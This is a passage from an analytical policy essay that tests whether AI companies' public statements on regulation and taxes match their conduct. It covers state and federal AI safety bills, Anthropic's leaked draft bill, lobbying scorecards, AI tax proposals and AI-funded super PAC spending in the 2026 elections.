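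OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 testimony. The bill had no licensing system, so in that respect it was less strict than what Altman had called for. OpenAI can answer that Altman wanted a federal agency, and that 50 different state regimes would be worse than one national system. If that was the reason, OpenAI should have treated other state bills the same way.

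OpenAI has not consistently treated AI regulation as a federal matter. In August 2024 it endorsed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels on AI-generated content. In 2026 it supported Illinois SB 3444, a state bill about catastrophic risks, which undercuts the defense that only rules about those risks need to be federal. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

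SB 3444 might have encouraged more developers to publish such reports. It would have required little new work from OpenAI, since SB 53 already required the company to publish similar documents in California. In return, people harmed by OpenAI's carelessness would have lost the right to sue over the worst disasters. Anthropic would have received the same protection but opposed the bill. Opposing a bill that offers a company valuable protection from lawsuits is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing a disclosure rule the company already follows.

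OpenAI's conduct on SB 53 fits its federal argument better. In August 2025, it urged Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements by complying with federal or European ones. In its letter, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI warned that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. The proposal could be a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but it could also replace an enforceable state law with a voluntary federal agreement that a company could leave. Which is more accurate depends on whether the federal standard was as strict as SB 53, who could enforce it, and whether the state's rules would apply again if the federal standard lapsed.

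After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed its steps toward harmonizing state and federal rules. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. These statements may be sincere, but they came too late to help the bill, so they are weak evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Tech:NYC, a trade group that Meta co-founded, warned that the bill could restrict innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and reduce the fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then both spoke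 favorably of it. A well-funded super PAC campaigned against one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

OpenAI's position on these bills seems to depend more on how much they would burden it than on whether they come from a state or Congress. But this pattern is based on only a handful of bills, and OpenAI could have changed its mind as its models improved. In its 2026 plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, it asked for audits and incident reporting, both of which SB 1047 would have required. A federal bill with both requirements would test whether OpenAI's objection in 2024 was really to a state setting the rules.

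### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Companies disagreed most openly over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for preemption that year, though Google wanted a national framework along with it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards, and Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, according to the Future of Life Institute. President Trump supported the budget bill, so Anthropic risked offending an administration that could hurt its business. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July.

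In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that offered federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency duties and audits among its main provisions. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Six days after the draft's release, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

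Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days before the draft bill appeared. The blueprint shows what OpenAI would like, but it doesn't settle where the company stands on the draft bill. A company shows what it will accept when it takes a position on a bill someone else wrote.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the House referred to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Licensed outside organizations would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, and the secretary of commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but not on consumer protection or the protection of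 minors, according to BillTrack50's summary. It meets several of the conditions companies have cited when opposing state bills, because it is federal, covers the leading developers together and would replace the patchwork of state rules.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices. The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic was asking for than a public essay, because it contained proposed legal wording and was not written for the public. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

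The draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the department could never set standards for evaluators. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have to weigh the harm from blocking the model, but the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

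The draft would also have overridden the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the general approach, saying the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. The draft was stronger in some respects than SB 53, which does not require outside evaluation, and Hashim praised the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would have prevented states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

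*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Cimino as saying that the draft's risk threshold came from California law. The numbers do match those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess in advance. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for planning may be much too high for deciding when to act in an emergency.

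Involving a court is reasonable because it can protect developers from arbitrary or political decisions. In June, Amodei had already made such protection a condition of giving the government power to block models, and Anthropic had recent experience of the kind of government action it feared, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier that year. But a law can guard against abuse without making the government go to court first. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the developer challenge the decision in court afterwards. Under that plan, a dangerous model would stay off the market during the dispute, while under Anthropic's draft it could remain available until a judge acted.

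After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise the preemption language and said the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement that the draft represented its framework. Even if Amodei is right, congressional offices received the draft as Anthropic's request. The revised wording will be better evidence than either statement. If it lets the government act before a court rules and leaves states more power, the original may have been a drafting failure. But if Anthropic changes only the wording that drew the most criticism, it is more likely that the company was protecting itself.

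### How scorecards code this conduct

Several organizations use records like these to rate companies. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on evidence that its staff collect. For one indicator, policy engagement, the staff summarize each company's conduct on the EU AI Act, state bills and preemption, with links to the evidence. The experts consider those summaries when grading.

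AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, kept a less formal record. It listed the positions that companies had registered on bills, linked to their letters and added its own blunt opinions. The two records disagree in revealing ways:

| Conduct | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final letter on SB 1047 | "Cautious support" | Neutral |
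| OpenAI on SB 53 | "No public stance" | Opposed |
| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | Not applicable | Critical, citing Clark |

Each disagreement comes from how coders decide what counts as a position. OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom argued against separate state requirements while SB 53 was pending, but it did not name the bill. A coder who requires a bill number will record no stance, while one who considers the letter's likely effect will record opposition. Clark's remarks on the RAISE Act are similarly ambiguous, because a co-founder who criticizes a bill may not be speaking for the company.

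Trade associations make a company's position harder to classify. The institute lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google but gives Meta, another TechNet member, "No public stance". On the RAISE Act, it counted the opposition of Meta's trade groups against Meta. A consistent rule would change at least one of these entries.

Dates and descriptions can also become inaccurate when coders summarize news reports. The institute says that OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 over models "like GPT-4", but the paper *Time* published dates from September 2022, before GPT-4's release, and discusses GPT-3. The institute also treats Anthropic's preference for federal rules, stated in its SB 53 endorsement, as a departure from its earlier support for state authority. Anthropic could reply that it can prefer a federal standard and still oppose a moratorium that doesn't include one.

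InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates companies' lobbying on climate policy, uses a more systematic method. Its analysts collect evidence from sources such as company websites, consultation responses, executives' speeches and financial filings, and sort it by policy question. They score each item against benchmarks drawn from climate science and government policy, using a five-point scale from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support). InfluenceMap combines these scores into a percentage for the company, scores its trade associations separately, and merges the two into a letter grade. It also measures how intensely the company lobbies, so that a silent company doesn't look the same as an active one with mixed views.

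A simplified version of the company score, where *s*ᵢ is the score of item *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, is

score = 50 + 25 × (Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ).

Suppose a coder gives equal weight to four pieces of Anthropic's record and awards +2 each for opposing the moratorium and endorsing SB 53. The other two, its SB 1047 amendment requests and its leaked draft, are open to interpretation. If the coder reads both as attempts to improve legislation and gives each +1, the average is 1.5 and Anthropic scores 87.5. If the coder instead reads both as attempts to weaken it and gives each −1, the average drops to 0.5 and the score drops 25 points to 62.5.

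AI policy also lacks an agreed benchmark for judging companies' positions. InfluenceMap can compare a company's climate position with the emission cuts needed to meet an agreed temperature goal, but a coder who marks an AI company down for supporting preemption is assuming that the state laws are better than the federal replacement. The Future of Life Institute has itself taken sides on some of these bills, including supporting SB 1047. That doesn't make its entries wrong, but they are worth checking against the linked letters.

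Scorecard publishers can reduce these problems by releasing their coding rules in advance, having two people code each item separately and reporting how often they disagree. For disputed amendment requests, they can give the score under both readings. A range of 62.5 to 87.5 is less convenient than a letter grade, but it shows how much of the rating depends on the coder's opinion.

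## Tax proposals compared with tax lobbying

A company can usually estimate the cost of a tax more precisely than the cost of a safety rule. Its support for a tax should therefore be easier to test, provided it has said what to tax, at what rate and from when. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tax ideas, but hardly any include a rate or a date. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have published comparable plans.

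### Endorsing a tax and listing one

The US government gets much of its revenue from taxes on work. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites official estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion. If AI replaced enough workers to cut payroll tax revenue by a tenth, corporate taxes would have to raise about 45% more to fill the gap.

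OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, suggests a shift toward taxing capital to address this problem. Fortune (2026) quotes its four examples: higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate income tax, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labor. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund, with AI companies supplying part of the initial money, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

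This would reverse recent US policy. The top tax rate is 20% on capital gains and 37% on wages, and a 2017 law cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). But OpenAI didn't say what any of these rates should be, and it calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so it could oppose a bill containing any of the four taxes without contradicting itself.

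Amodei has been more specific. In a 2025 interview he suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as calling this a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was not in his economic interest. This is the closest either company has come to endorsing a particular tax. But he named no bill or starting date, and Anthropic's later policy papers don't repeat the 3% figure.

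Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) covers nine groups of policies, including taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small units of text that models process. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its own revenue, but also that the ideas were not necessarily its positions. It endorsed faster permits for data centers and power lines more clearly, saying in the same document that it had "consistently advocated" them.

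It had a technical reason to leave the choice of tax open. The document describes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who think a token tax may be suitable while people do most of the consuming, but a tax on computing power may work better if AI systems become major consumers.

In its June 2026 economic framework, Anthropic (2026) listed capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, but only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. Even then it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", though it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic didn't specify in the framework which peak it meant. US unemployment reached about 25% in the 1930s and nearly 15% in April 2020.

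Anthropic was more willing to recommend tax breaks. For an economy with about 5% unemployment, it proposed tax credits for companies that adopt AI but keep their workers, which would help its own customers. It also proposed letting publicly seeded savings accounts hold shares in AI companies. The framework doesn't specify whether the companies would have to donate the shares, which would cost them money, or the accounts would buy them, which could raise the companies' share prices.

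| Statement | What the tax would fall on | Rate | Start or trigger | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Revenue from model use | 3% | — | "Reasonable solution" |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Tokens or computing power, among others | — | Serious job losses | Worth studying |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Capital gains, corporate income, AI returns, automated labor | — | — | Exploratory |
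| Amodei, June 2026 | "Relevant companies" or capital gains | — | Lasting fall in demand for labor | "Could" pay for a basic income |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Capital gains, consumption or AI use | — | Unprecedented unemployment | Not ready to advocate |

### Tax breaks the companies sought or accepted

OpenAI was much more precise when it asked for a subsidy. In a letter to the White House on October 27, 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed extending an existing tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, AI data centers and electrical grid equipment. The credit is worth 35%, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), so a $10 billion data center that qualified in full would receive $3.5 billion. The credit would go to the data center's owner, which is often one of OpenAI's suppliers, but OpenAI could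 benefit through lower prices.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted in November, writing that OpenAI had also asked for grants or loan guarantees that could prop up its data center investments. This part of her criticism goes too far, because Lehane's letter requested that aid for manufacturers of supplies such as transformers and copper. The tax credit request did explicitly cover data centers.

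OpenAI could want the government to subsidize construction now and tax the profits later without contradicting itself. But the public would pay for the subsidy immediately, while the tax revenue would depend on OpenAI making profits and on Congress passing a tax that OpenAI has not yet defined.

AI companies also benefit from a July 2025 law that lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research immediately. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls for Congress to repeal the equipment provision for data centers. That provision mainly benefits companies by letting them save on taxes earlier. At a 21% tax rate, deducting $10 billion of servers reduces a profitable company's taxes by $2.1 billion in total. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, those savings would be worth about $1.81 billion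 today at an 8% discount rate, so deducting the full cost immediately is worth about $290 million more.

Meta told investors in 2025 that the law would significantly reduce its federal tax payments. That doesn't show that Meta lobbied for it, and almost every company takes the deductions it is allowed. Microsoft lobbied on tax in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), but the topic alone doesn't show what the company wanted.

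Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. At a 6% rate, the exemption saves a company $600 million on $10 billion of servers. Louisiana passed a sales-tax break for data centers in 2024, months before Meta announced a $10 billion data center there. The timing suggests the two were connected, but an observer would need letters, state lobbying reports or the incentive agreement to show that Meta had asked for the law.

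Anthropic does not appear to have requested a tax credit for its own data centers. Like a tax credit, the faster permits it wants would make them cheaper to build, but at a smaller direct cost to taxpayers.

### Few positions on actual tax bills

Members of Congress made at least four relevant proposals in the summer of 2026. The details below come from Osmonbekov and Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Thomson Reuters) and the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026).

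| Sponsor | Proposal | Known company position |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders, June | One-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares | Altman agreed that the public should have a stake |
| Senator Warner, July (S. 5054) | End the immediate write-off for AI data centers | None found |
| Senator Wyden, August | Low single-digit tax on data center revenue; end the write-off for new data centers | None found |
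| Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee, August | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | None found |

Altman's agreement with Sanders doesn't specify the size of the public stake, which is the most important number. In a company worth $900 billion, a 1% stake would be worth $9 billion and a 50% stake $450 billion.

The House bill would set the tax at 3% at current levels of unemployment, the rate Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had suggested, and raise it if unemployment rose. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes, and neither responded. Companies ignore reporters for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence of opposition. But Amodei had already discussed almost the same tax, so the question should have been fairly easy for Anthropic to answer.

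There appears to be no public record of either company lobbying for or against any of the four proposals. Axios' summaries of their lobbying reports for the first half of 2026 don't mention tax. Anthropic reported contact with the Treasury, but taxation was not among its seven issue codes for the second quarter. The reports for July to September are the first that could include the three later proposals, so an observer should search them for S. 5054 and data center taxes.

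Disclosure reports can also omit requests for tax breaks. The lobbying law exempts answers to a published government request for comments, so OpenAI didn't have to report Lehane's letter as lobbying. Wyden's staff invited comments on their plan until August 31. A company that sent comments could publish them, and outsiders would learn more from them than from another general statement about fairness.

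### Who would pay, and when

A tax on profits costs a company nothing while it is losing money. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Warren's letter. US companies can also generally use past losses to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. If a company with large past losses made $10 billion in a year, it would pay tax on only $2 billion, so raising the corporate rate from 21% to 28% would cost it $140 million instead of $700 million. A loss-making company can therefore endorse a higher corporate tax at little cost for years, just as it can sign a contract to share very large profits.

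OpenAI's other suggestions also cost it little at present. Investors and employees, not OpenAI, pay capital gains tax when they sell their shares, though this could be expensive for executives. A tax on "sustained" AI returns would apply only after high profits had lasted for some time. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) classes automation taxes as taxes on employers. They could reduce demand for OpenAI's products, but OpenAI would not pay them on its sales. Anthropic's list includes a direct tax on AI sales, but only if unemployment reaches a level that may never occur.

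Economists with no stake in OpenAI might choose the same taxes. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that a tax on AI has two conflicting aims, since the more it slows adoption, the less there is to tax, and that taxing capital generally is more promising. OpenAI's preference for taxing capital is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Support for a bill with a specific rate would be stronger evidence, especially once OpenAI was profitable.

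A revenue tax has the opposite problem, because companies owe it even when they make no profit. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, makes this objection to the data center tax. If *t* is the tax rate on revenue and *m* is profit as a share of revenue, then

share of profit taken = *t* / *m*.

A 3% tax on revenue takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin, but 150% of the profit of one with a 2% margin. So a company could oppose this tax even if it sincerely wants to pay more tax.

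Wyden's tax would fall on data center operators. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI run large data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they would pay mainly through higher prices. The plan would assign a minimum revenue to data centers that a company uses for its own products, so that Google, for example, couldn't avoid the tax by charging itself nothing.

In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson criticize the Warner and Wyden plans as complex and harmful to investment. Yet they estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05%. A company that called the bill a disaster for the American economy would have to explain why it expected a much larger effect.

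### A 3% tax on revenue

Suppose OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion. A 3% tax on revenue would cost OpenAI about $300 million and Anthropic about $510 million, whether or not they made a profit. If sales stayed at that level for a year, they would owe about $1.2 billion and $2 billion. The 35% credit on a $10 billion data center would be worth $3.5 billion, or nearly three years of OpenAI's tax.

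Under the House bill, the 2% token tax would replace the 3% revenue tax only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. For OpenAI, that would mean more than $15 billion of tokens in the quarter. This could happen if the law counted free use of ChatGPT at market prices.

The companies would not bear the whole tax, since they could raise their prices. In a competitive market, the share that customers pay is roughly

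share passed on = *ε*ₛ / (*ε*ₛ + *ε*),

where *ε* and *ε*ₛ again measure how much customers and suppliers respond to a 1% price rise. If *ε* = 0.5 and *ε*ₛ = 2, customers pay 80% of the tax. OpenAI would then bear $60 million of its $300 million and Anthropic about $100 million of its $510 million, plus the profit on any sales they lost. Nobody knows the real figures, and a market with a few large sellers may behave differently. The companies would have to absorb more if customers could easily switch to untaxed models, such as open-weight ones that they run themselves.

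A revenue tax is nevertheless a fairly good test of sincerity for OpenAI and Anthropic. It grows with the company, unlike a fixed compliance cost, and AI accounts for nearly all of their sales. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and might owe tax on only a small part of it. Support from a company with little AI revenue means less. Osmonbekov reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay a 10% tax on AI tokens. That rate is higher than Amodei's, but DuckDuckGo probably uses far fewer tokens than its main rival, Google.

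### Paying before the law requires it

If Amodei considers a 3% tax reasonable, Anthropic could start paying it now, because the US Treasury accepts gifts. Outsiders could verify a payment of $510 million for the third quarter, and it would be far more convincing than an interview. It would exceed the $350 million that Anthropic committed in June, which Huamani describes as $200 million for economic research and $150 million for fellowships. That commitment is about 17% of a year's tax at the third-quarter rate of sales. Anthropic also controls how it spends the money, and fellows who help communities use AI may bring it customers.

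The usual reply is that a company that pays alone only helps its rivals, who could spend the same amount on chips and staff. Anthropic makes this argument about slowing down, writing in its framework that a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". On the page that accompanied Amodei's June essay, Anthropic added that voluntary action is no substitute for rules that hold all companies to the same standard.

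The formula for passing on a tax supports this reply. When every company pays, customers have few ways to avoid the higher price. If Anthropic alone raised its prices, many would switch to a competitor. With *ε* = 8 instead of 0.5, Anthropic could pass on only 20% of the cost, and its share of the $510 million would rise from about $100 million to about $410 million. A sincere company might reasonably refuse to pay that much every quarter.

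The reply is weaker when the payments are smaller. Amodei wrote in June that AI companies should cover the electricity price increases their data centers cause, and that Anthropic had already pledged to do so. Anthropic evidently thought it could afford that without waiting for a law, though the pledge may also benefit the company by reducing local opposition to new data centers.

Competition doesn't justify silence either, because rivals would also pay the tax. Anthropic could endorse the House bill, propose a different rate or say which provision it can't accept. Suppose the tax would cost Anthropic $2 billion a year for ten years, and its endorsement raised the bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The endorsement would then cost Anthropic an expected $400 million, or $80 million if customers ended up paying 80% of the tax.

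## Super PACs and other election money

AI companies, their executives and their investors also spend money to influence elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. One of the two dominant networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit at its center.

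Election filings fill one gap in the lobbying record, because a super PAC has to report whether each advertisement supports or opposes a candidate.

### From a donor to an advertisement

Election money often passes through several organizations before it pays for an ad, and the disclosure rules differ at each step. Most of the sums in the table come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat.

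| Step | Example | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor to super PAC | Greg and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future, $25 million | Donor's name, employer, date, amount | Promises of later gifts |
| Donor to nonprofit | Anthropic to Public First Action, $40 million | Whatever either side chooses to announce | Other donors; the terms of the gift |
| Nonprofit to super PAC | Public First Action to Jobs and Democracy, $15.4 million | The nonprofit's name and the amount | Who funded the nonprofit |
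| Super PAC to affiliate | Leading the Future to Think Big, $20 million | Both committees, date, amount | Which donor's money it was |
| Affiliate to supplier | Think Big to Lantern Production Consultants, $21.3 million | Supplier, purpose, amount | Whom the supplier pays |
| Advertisement to voter | Think Big's ad for a Utah Democrat | The committee's name | Its donors and their interest in AI |

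Super PACs regularly report their receipts, spending and cash to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, they must also report individual ads within 48 hours if they spend $10,000 or more, or within 24 hours if they spend $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election. Digital Freedom Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) is a typical example. The committee spent almost $3 million on direct mail and split the cost evenly between two candidates in Ohio's Senate race, Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown. Its treasurer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it hadn't coordinated with a candidate.

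Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group, so it doesn't have to name its donors. It has given $24.3 million to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First PAC, which backs both. Anyone who looks up these super PACs' donors will find Public First Action but usually can't trace the money further. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are public because Anthropic announced them.

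Leading the Future names its donors but makes it harder to see who ultimately receives its money. *The Intercept* analyzed both networks' filings in late October (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, had spent $17.4 million since December through a new Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, used another Delaware company, Lantern. Both companies supplied a wide mix of services, and in May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that they may be hiding the real consultants, pollsters and advertisers. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the FEC lacks the quorum it needs to act on the complaint. Hidden donors make it harder to judge a company's sincerity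 than hidden suppliers do, because a supplier's name rarely reveals what the donor wants.

The ads are a poor guide to the donors' aims. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's side also ran an ad in North Carolina that criticized federal immigration enforcement and another in Texas that told officials to "seal the border", according to News From The States. None of the ads that Koltai singles out mentions AI.

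Voters' dislike of AI money may explain this. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew the candidate had help from an AI super PAC. But the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll. An observer can learn more from a committee's choice of candidates than from its ads.

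### Money promised, received and spent

Early in 2026, Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million, but its filing showed only about $50 million received. In February, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) also put the donors' contributions at $50 million. The difference was mostly money that donors had promised but not yet paid. A donor can announce a pledge without spending anything and drop it later.

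Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Leading the Future had received $75.5 million by March 31. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and the Brockmans $25 million between them. Sludge (2026) had listed Andreessen and Horowitz at $12.5 million each, so both apparently doubled their gifts in the first quarter, while the Brockmans did not. Sludge also names Joe Lonsdale as a donor, so his warning that Anthropic's approach to regulation could create an oligopoly came from a funder of the opposing campaign.

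Koltai, citing FEC filings, reports that the network has now received the full $125 million. But Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, and Stan reports that it ended the election with just over $20 million. Together these come to a little over $72 million, which is close to Transformer's total but about $50 million short of Koltai's. Double counting could explain part of the gap, since adding up the receipts of every committee in the network counts twice the $40 million that Leading the Future passed to its two affiliates.

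Fundraising claims can make a group look much more active than it is. The two largest AI groups said they had raised more than $200 million. A CNBC analysis found that they had spent at least $44 million on candidates by the end of June (reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

| Network | Announced or committed | Known receipts | Known payments | Cash left |
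|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | $75.5 million by March 31 | About $52 million, including $40 million to affiliates | Just over $20 million |
| Public First Action | — | $40 million from Anthropic; other donors not public | $24.3 million to its super PACs | Not public |
| Meta's committees | About $65 million | — | — | — |

Readers can find final totals in the super PACs' post-election reports. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) on December 3, covering October 15 to November 23.

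Meta's committees work mainly in state elections. They include the American Technology Excellence Project, which is active in several states, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta had committed about $65 million to its committees by February 2026, which may differ from what they spent. The $79 million count leaves out this state money because it covers only Congress. Meta's contributions are easy to attribute because they come from the company itself. They support candidates who favor lighter AI rules, which is consistent with Meta's refusal to sign the EU code of practice.

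State races can be harder to follow because each state has its own disclosure rules. In Delaware, a new organization with links to the AI industry paid for a burst of ads in the Democratic primary for attorney general (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*).

Google, Microsoft and xAI are not among Leading the Future's largest donors, but they or their executives may still have been involved in the elections. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, was the biggest donor of the 2024 campaign, but he supported Trump and other Republicans for reasons that went far beyond AI.

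### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York state assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Bores, a former employee of the software company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in October 2025. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the primary would effectively choose his successor.

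The AI industry had spent more than $2.4 million against Bores by April, according to Sludge. By Stan's count, Leading the Future eventually spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favor. *The Intercept* puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, perhaps because the two counts include different committees. On June 23, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

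Leading the Future was probably trying to warn other legislators when it spent $8.1 million to keep one person out of the 435-member House. Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act six months before the primary, so the spending came too late to stop the law. Spending that much on one race makes more sense if hundreds of other politicians are deterred from writing similar bills. The spending is therefore strong evidence that the network opposes laws like the RAISE Act, whatever it says about wanting sensible national rules.

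Neither network gained much from its spending on Bores's race. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and he lost. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told *The Intercept* that the money had mainly drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Nobody knows how he would have done without either network, so his loss doesn't show that Leading the Future's attack worked or that Public First's support failed.

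Disclosure in the race was uneven. New Yorkers could look up the Brockmans' contribution to the network attacking Bores, but not who had paid for most of the support for him, because much of it probably came through Jobs and Democracy, which got most of its money from Public First Action.

By late June, groups that Fortune (2026) calls "pro-safety" had spent more on the 2026 elections than "pro-innovation" groups, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million.

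### From contested primaries to safe seats

The Bores race accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. They spent far less on the general election. *The Intercept* found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it on competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million.

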